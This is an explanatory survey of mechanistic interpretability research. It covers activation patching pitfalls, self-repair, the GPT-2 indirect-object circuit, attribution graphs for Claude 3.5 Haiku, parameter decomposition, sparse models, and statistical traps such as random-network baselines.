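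The choice of score also matters. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, so a plot of probabilities exaggerates the effect of parts that act where probability rises steeply with the logit. Probabilities can also hide harmful parts. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's logit. After a name swap, the model gave the original name an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda found both heads using the difference in logits but only one using probability.

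The difference in logits can also make damage look like partial restoration. Suppose a patch only damages the model, so that both names get the same logit. The score rises from −3 to 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 3)/6 = 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each name's logit separately.

### When later parts compensate

Removing an important part can have only a small effect, because later layers can compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, using prompts about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's answer. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct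 effect. The team had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of their usual input.

In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more than before. Some later MLP layers, which normally lowered the answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches parts off at random during training and might otherwise have explained the effect by teaching the network to cope without them.

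Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

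Part of the effect doesn't require any other head or layer to change. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is 1.02. The change in the logit is

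(1.02 − 1) × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

This rescaling alone reduces a loss of 0.5 to about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for 30% of self-repair. Some of what researchers measure is therefore a side effect of division, not the backup system that the word "repair" suggests.

### Silencing one side of the brain, then both

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the Hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Testing parts one at a time can therefore make each one look unnecessary. Researchers can address this by also disabling the parts together, and a study of mice shows how much this can reveal.

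Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence neurons in the premotor cortex, where activity before a movement indicates what the animal is about to do. After they briefly silenced one hemisphere, this activity quickly returned to what it would have been, but it did not recover after they silenced both. The one-sided test alone would have suggested that the activity hardly matters, but it was needed to show that one hemisphere can restore the other. They also cut the fibres connecting the hemispheres and found that each could maintain the activity on its own.

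A follow-up showed that this organisation varies between animals. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, trained mice to feel an object with their whiskers, wait, and then lick left or right. Silencing one hemisphere during the wait reduced correct choices only from 83.9% to 77.3% on average. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its information about the choice while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere removed the information from the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. When the researchers trained other mice with the object on the left side instead of the right, the dominant hemisphere switched. Two networks trained on the same task might differ in which parts can replace others, so a redundancy found in one model needs to be checked in others.

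Compensation in a brain can also build up during the experiment. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced an area called LIP on one side of the brain. This biased perceptual decisions, but the bias faded while the area was still silent and was smaller in later sessions. Self-repair in a language model with fixed weights happens within a single run, so researchers can repeat the same ablation without the model adapting to it.

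### Effects through a dormant path

Researchers often try to change one feature without disturbing the rest of an activation by patching a subspace, which means copying only the component along one or a few chosen directions. The resulting change in output can come from a path that the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (u, v). The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read v, and a positive v would make the model answer "Mary", but v is 0 on every ordinary input, so the model must be getting the name from another part. A researcher patches from a "Mary" run, (1, 0), into a "John" run, (−1, 0). Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), and the output doesn't change. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1), and the model answers "Mary" because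 v is now positive.

The diagonal direction passes both of the usual tests, even though the model doesn't normally use it to produce the answer. A probe can read the name from it because it includes a number that holds the name, which the model ignores. Patching it changes the answer through a second number, which is always 0 unless a researcher interferes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits Makelov and colleagues (2023) with showing that subspace patching can create illusions through alternative pathways. Patching the whole activation is a useful check, because a direction having a much larger effect than the whole activation is reason to suspect an illusion.

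The risk is greater when a training program searches for the direction that changes the output most, because nothing in the search favors the network's usual path. *Whose Effect Is It?* describes one way the search can find a different path. An attention weight α close to 0 becomes large only if the attention score rises by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 when α is 0.01. A learned direction can produce a rise that large where patching the whole activation does not. With attention weights held fixed, whole-activation patching kept 90% of its effect, but most of the learned direction's effect through other paths depended on changing those weights.

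### Activations that no input would produce

An intervention can also put later layers into a state they would never otherwise be in. Zhang and Nanda saw this in GPT-2 small when they corrupted the sentence about John and Mary. On clean sentences, the name movers put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. After a name swap, they worked as before, with the two names exchanged. After random noise, they split their attention between the names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. The noise removed the information about who was giving the milk, but it also disrupted the heads that would have used it.

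This changes the results of patching. A group of earlier heads largely determines what the name movers do. Restoring those heads' clean activations gave a normalised effect of 1.04 after a name swap, slightly more than full recovery, but only 0.49 after noise. Another head normally helps by detecting that a name is repeated, but noise made it look harmful.

Zero ablation has similar problems. In the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been adding to it, only because the normalization divisor changed. Patching between two similar sentences is safer because each activation is one the model really produces. The combination may still be unnatural, since later layers receive one head's output from a sentence about Mary and everything else from a sentence about John.

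A neuroscience study of songbirds exposed the same weakness in a standard technique. An adult male zebra finch sings a fixed courtship song that he learned when young. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller area called Nif sends HVC excitatory input. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed Nif in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were close to normal. The researchers temporarily silenced Nif in five other birds with a drug. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC.

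The team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped immediately and its pattern during singing changed, then both recovered over the next few days, as did the song. Birds with damage on both sides recovered their songs without singing in the meantime, so practice can't explain the recovery. HVC could produce the song without Nif, but not straight after losing an input it normally received. Someone who had only used the drug might have concluded that Nif stores or computes part of the song. Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but not any information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires.

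Researchers cannot wait for a network to recover from losing a part, because its weights don't change by themselves. They could retrain it without the part, but it might then learn a new solution, whereas the birds' silence ruled out relearning. Mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average, is a simpler test. If a head adds the same vector on every input, zeroing that vector may severely disrupt the layers that rely on it, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. The head's contribution is permissive in Otchy and colleagues' sense, because a constant can't carry information about the input.

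### From mattering to having a job

Hu and colleagues cite the songbird study to explain the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. To tell possible roles apart, they recommend working out, for each one, where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

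Suppose patching one head has a large effect on how the model completes the sentence about John and Mary. The head might copy the name it attends to, favour whichever name came second, or lower the logit of the repeated name. All three would help the model answer "Mary". If the sentence starts "Mary and John" and John is still the giver, a head that favours the second name should now push the model towards the wrong answer, "John". Measuring the two logits separately distinguishes copying from suppression, because copying raises Mary's logit and suppression lowers John's. A stricter test of copying is to force the head to attend to "John", which should raise John's logit.

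Some predictions concern activity inside the model. If the earlier heads in GPT-2 small direct the name movers' attention, then restoring those heads' activations should restore that attention as well as the final answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, restoring them after a name swap nearly did so. The restored attention supports the proposed job more than the recovered answer does, because many other changes could have recovered the answer.

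A part's role also depends on which other parts receive its output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching distinguishes them by changing what A sends to one chosen recipient while all others receive A's original output. If altering only the direct route from A to the output has no effect, A must be working through other parts.

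Even a role that passes these tests has been shown only for the kinds of prompt in the experiment. A head that copies names in sentences about shops and milk might do something else in computer code. Before claiming that copying is its general job, a researcher would have to predict what the head does in code and test that prediction.

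## How much of a model's computation have circuit maps explained?

Once researchers have worked out what individual parts of a model do, they can try to join them into a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out a computation. The best-known circuit in a language model handles sentences like the one about John and Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper calls the task indirect object identification because the model has to predict the name of the indirect object, the person who receives the milk. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

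### A circuit built by hand

The team worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that affected the two names' logits directly, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the input. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so patching removed the repetition of a name and kept most other information. The circuit they found has three main steps:

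1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, supply the same information by a longer route.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John".
3. The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

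The full list has 26 heads in seven groups. It includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which take over when researchers remove the regular ones. Only four of the eight closely resemble regular name movers before the removal. Removing all the regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had caused this compensation, but similar behavior, called the Hydra effect, was later found in a model trained without dropout.

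The team tested the circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference, but a smaller version without the backup and negative heads kept roughly as much. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete. If a model had two separate routes to an answer and either was enough, a circuit containing only one of them would score perfectly. Researchers can detect the missing route by removing the included one from both the circuit and the full model, because the circuit then fails while the model still works.

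Wang and colleagues ran this second test with many choices of heads to remove. The circuit and the model differed little when the heads were chosen at random. But when the team searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found a gap of 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the model's original score. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which the team kept running throughout. Removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task.

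The circuit suggested a way to fool the model. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

### Later tests of the same circuit

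Researchers have tested their methods on this circuit more than on any other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls it the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, but warns that other models and tasks may not divide into such distinct groups of heads. The choice of prompts also affected which heads were identified. With a common alternative, in which one name replaces another, a standard patching score would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26.

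The 87% also depends on how the circuit is tested. Wang and colleagues specified connections between heads but tested the circuit by removing whole heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested the connections instead and found that the score is highly sensitive to such choices.

An explanation of how a model works should also cover its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that the circuit does not reproduce many of GPT-2 small's wrong answers. Restoring some of the heads that the original team had left out substantially improved the match, and correct answers mostly stayed correct. Those heads had looked unimportant partly because the original score was an average over sentences that the model nearly always gets right.

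Even within GPT-2 small, there may be several circuits for the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. Circuits differ more between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined billion-parameter models. In one, removing the heads that looked like name movers improved performance by 7 percentage points, while removing the previous-token heads reduced it by 82 points. In another, OLMo, removing the previous-token heads helped slightly. Searching for heads that resemble those in the GPT-2 circuit would therefore have misled a researcher about both models.

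### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have written programs to do it. One early algorithm, ACDC, tests connections one at a time. It replaces what each connection carries with activations from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. Faster algorithms use gradients to estimate the effects of all these replacements, as attribution patching does, or train on-off switches to keep as few parts as possible. *CircuitKIT* (2026) brings six algorithms together and compares the attention heads they select in GPT-2 small with those found by hand.

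These programs return a list of parts and connections but not what each part does, so someone still has to work that out, as Wang and colleagues did. The list can also be very long. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from SAE features have needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

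### Anthropic's circuit tracing

MLP layers are hard to include in a circuit because a feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons.

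In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all the MLP layers together. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output there and at every later layer:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and active features, much as it does for an SAE.

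Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The team excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text.

Half isn't good enough for studying a particular answer, so the team builds a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs as "error nodes", and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local model's outputs match the original's exactly, but only because the team has added back what the replacement failed to predict.

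With everything else frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. These products are the connections in an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through features and error nodes to the possible next tokens. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. If a feature for "the sum ends in 5" gets 4 from one feature, 1 from another and 1 from an error node, a sixth of its input is unexplained.

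A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute size of each connection and scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of connections, then the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers two-step paths, A³ three-step paths, and so on. Keeping only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand and test the groups in the original model.

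### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest graphs is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Parallel paths use the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate the sum at about 92, and together the paths favour 95.

Some intermediate step like the pair feature is necessary because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the inputs. Before its threshold is applied, a feature that reads the inputs directly adds separate contributions from the two numbers, so its values for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its values for 1+3 and 2+4. If it is positive for the first two sums, it must also be positive for at least one of the others, neither of which equals 5.

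When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had used 9 for both final digits. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. These results are better evidence that last digits have their own path than for any exact account of what happens on that path.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check, because the team could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had first mistaken the 6-and-9 feature for a feature of sums ending in 5 when they looked at ordinary text examples. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusing requests, which can't be checked against a complete set of inputs.

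Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to many other behaviours of Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate reflects their own judgement of how often the method was useful, and doesn't measure how much of the model they explained. They chose their published examples from the successes, and write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Several groups have since built their own versions of the method. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability work, these generally produce sensible graphs with some missing or uninterpretable pieces.

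### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission is how attention patterns form. Because the method freezes them, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph omits that an attention head found that word because "Aunt" came before it, a mechanism researchers had already worked out in much smaller models.

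Circuit maps can leave out a crucial step, as one multiple-choice example shows. Haiku answers "B" when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes this answer to the letter B in the question and omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but they had to search for them separately and still couldn't explain the whole mechanism.

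Graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are normally suppressed when it recognises the subject. Explaining an invented answer requires knowing why those features were inactive, but inactive features don't appear unless someone adds them. In the graph for one malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

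The features that do appear may be connected differently from the model's own parts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder trained on a small model with a known multi-step circuit. The transcoder replaced the steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs still matched, and the penalty on active features encouraged the change. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case themselves. When a prompt mentioned Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not.

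Interventions on the original model help catch errors like these. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that their procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer match the graph. They rely most on changes in the model's final answer.

### Why small replacement errors matter

A replacement can look accurate and still lose much of what a model has learned. Researchers often report the percentage of loss recovered:

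recovered = (L_zero − L_replaced) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the original model's loss, L_replaced is its loss with the learned features in place of the original activations, and L_zero is its loss with those activations set to zero. Suppose these are 2, 3 and 12. The replacement then recovers 9 of the 10 units of loss that zeroing added, or 90%. But the typical probability the model gives the correct token falls from 13.5% to 5%. The percentage recovered is high because zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost any replacement would be better.

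An SAE's effect on a model's loss is easier to judge when expressed as the amount of training that would produce the same loss. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that replacing the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE made it about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

A circuit map has to replace many layers of the model, and the errors compound from layer to layer. Suppose features supply 80% of the input to every node in a graph and error nodes supply the rest. Along a path of four steps, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the influence can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. On one real prompt, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders accounted for similar shares of the inputs to important nodes, 78% and 80%. But only 37% of the influence on the output could be traced back to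 the prompt's words with ordinary transcoders, compared with 61% with cross-layer ones. Much of the appeal of cross-layer transcoders is that they shorten the paths, though some of the steps they leave out may be real steps in the model's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they predicted the size of the effects less accurately.

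### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction in the activations and write one direction in response. For example, the four input weights in the small XOR network are all 1, and they form a single piece that computes x1 + x2 and sends the result to both hidden units. A neuron-by-neuron description would list that addition twice.

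A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further requirements. Researchers introduced two versions in 2025 and tested them mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The pieces had to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed for any given input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, also had to leave the output unchanged.

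The last requirement excludes some misleading answers. For example, two pieces might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both has no effect but removing only one does harm. The method has to count both, because both affect the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would do the most damage.

The result had about 10,000 active pieces in 24 matrices, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces running, and how much of its original training would have given the same loss:

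| Pieces running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces rated above zero in importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Stricter cut-offs lowered the last figure to 8%. A rise in loss of just 0.01 was equivalent to losing 18% of the training, so even a small error late in training can represent a large setback. The third and fourth rows also suggest that pieces with an importance of zero are still useful collectively. The adversary could make the model's output useless by removing such pieces if it searched for 160 steps, but not if it searched for only 20.

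Unlike circuit tracing, this method covers attention. Many of its pieces span several heads. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". For the MLP layers, the method predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but not when both were trained for the same objective.

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Keeping only six pieces of the model raises this to 0.895. Some of them carry information about the princess's gender forward to the next word, and the others respond to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun. But when the adversary could partly restore the omitted pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" but don't include the parts of the model that suppress other words.

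Pruning the graph with the adversary present left 150 pieces, and even those kept the probability at only 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand all 150. They suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, because researchers usually test a circuit using only one way of removing everything outside it. No one can compute an answer from their graph alone, either, because it records how strongly pieces influence one another but not the functions that connect them.

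In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) apply a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They tie each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, and train the pieces on that matrix instead of on the whole model's output. This makes the method easier to scale, but it also makes their result a weaker test of whether the pieces jointly reproduce the model. They used the method to recover mechanisms of indirect object identification.

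### Training models with fewer connections

A different approach is to make the model simpler from the start. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Circuits for 20 simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

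One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a model closes quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects the opening quotation mark, and another detects its type. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the quoted text. The model still does the task almost perfectly when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and deleting the circuit's nodes severely harms performance.

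Another circuit distinguishes nested lists from flat ones by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1, so a threshold between them works. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The team predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction is a stronger success than the "Mary" trick, because few people would have guessed the weakness from the task alone.

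The bracket circuit is more connected to the rest of the network than its diagram suggests. Its six main channels have 283 outside connections, and the parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

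These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, worked less well.

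### One prompt, one behaviour, one model

As of late 2026, which map is the largest or most complete depends on what it is supposed to explain:

| Map | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One behaviour of GPT-2 small, using attention heads | MLP layers and many of the model's errors |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features | Attention patterns and error nodes |
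| Gao and colleagues | A few simple behaviours in specially trained models | Models that people actually use |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Nearly all the weight matrices of a small language model | What most of the pieces do together |

The dictionary for Haiku is the largest of these, but most of its 30 million features are not part of any explained circuit. Goodfire's neuron descriptions cover a 35-billion-parameter model and include connections between neurons, but they don't explain how the neurons produce an answer either. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model seems to be the most complete map of a whole language model's weights, but only a few behaviours have been traced through it. Nobody appears to have explained a whole language model, even a small one.

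To explain one prompt, a circuit map has to account for one output. To explain a behaviour, it also has to predict what happens on new prompts, including those the model gets wrong. The quotation-mark circuit comes closest to this. Explaining a whole model requires doing the same for behaviours that nobody picked in advance, and having many single-prompt graphs doesn't guarantee that. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active for all of them. Similar graphs can therefore contain different features, and people have to decide which features count as the same.

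The adversarial test in parameter decomposition is partly meant to solve this problem. If one set of pieces explains the princess sentence and another explains a sentence about brackets, a model running both sets should still give the right output for each. Researchers could then merge explanations of single prompts into explanations of behaviours, and eventually of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know whether their pieces are robust enough for that, or how robust they would need to be.

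## Why do convincing explanations turn out false or fail to repeat?

An explanation that fits a network's behavior on one sentence may fail on the next, and some analyses return an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. In a famous example from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations.

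In December 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* described the same experiment on a network. The team took BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, but gave it random weights instead of trained ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether the principal components of each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, even though the network had learned nothing.

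A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed when there is no real relationship. Someone who tests 10,000 neurons unrelated to sentiment at a threshold of 0.05 should therefore expect about 500 of them to pass by chance. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The correlation needed to pass rises to about 0.26, so a neuron with a real correlation of 0.2 would probably fail. Less strict corrections limit the share of false positives among the results that pass. The BERT team copied the salmon study by leaving out any correction, and they don't expect their weak correlations to survive one.

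A correction would not remove their other result, that a probe could predict sentiment from the random network better than chance. Even a random network gives each word a consistent vector, so the average of a sentence's word vectors still depends on whether the sentence contains "wonderful" or "awful". The vectors do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

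The team then trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 random versions of it, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant by the end of the model. The model appears to learn some geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

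### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as "fragility":

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, or on the particular sample, seed or settings | 500 of 10,000 unrelated neurons pass a test |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A researcher looks for a single direction when the network stores the property in a more complicated form |
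| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two redundant routes gives a perfect circuit |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures something other than what the claim is about | A probe's accuracy becomes evidence that the network computes a property |

The random BERT result involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Statistical corrections and larger samples reduce estimation error, and comparing with random networks exposes many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to fix because more data of the same kind will fit all the competing explanations.

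### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well automatic descriptions of its features predict where those features are active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores can tell a trained network from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active.

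In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was larger in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In a control, each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, and scores fell to roughly chance. So the readable features in the random networks seem to depend on words having consistent vectors.

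Readable features can survive random weights. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active, but their directions are now the columns of WD, and an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random MLPs make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

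The scores didn't reflect one difference between the features. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. A feature for a single word is easy to describe accurately, so it scores well even if the network has computed very little. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs find more than such simple features in trained models, but they object to using a high average score as evidence of it.

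### 45,543 readings of one XOR network

Many explanations can also fit the same trained network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks trained to compute XOR that were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation of a certain kind. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units, the team ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates such as AND and OR, with every gate's value following from the gates before it. They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per subnetwork.

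They also searched in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and intervening on units to find ones that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions together reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four functions. The team couldn't list every circuit in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

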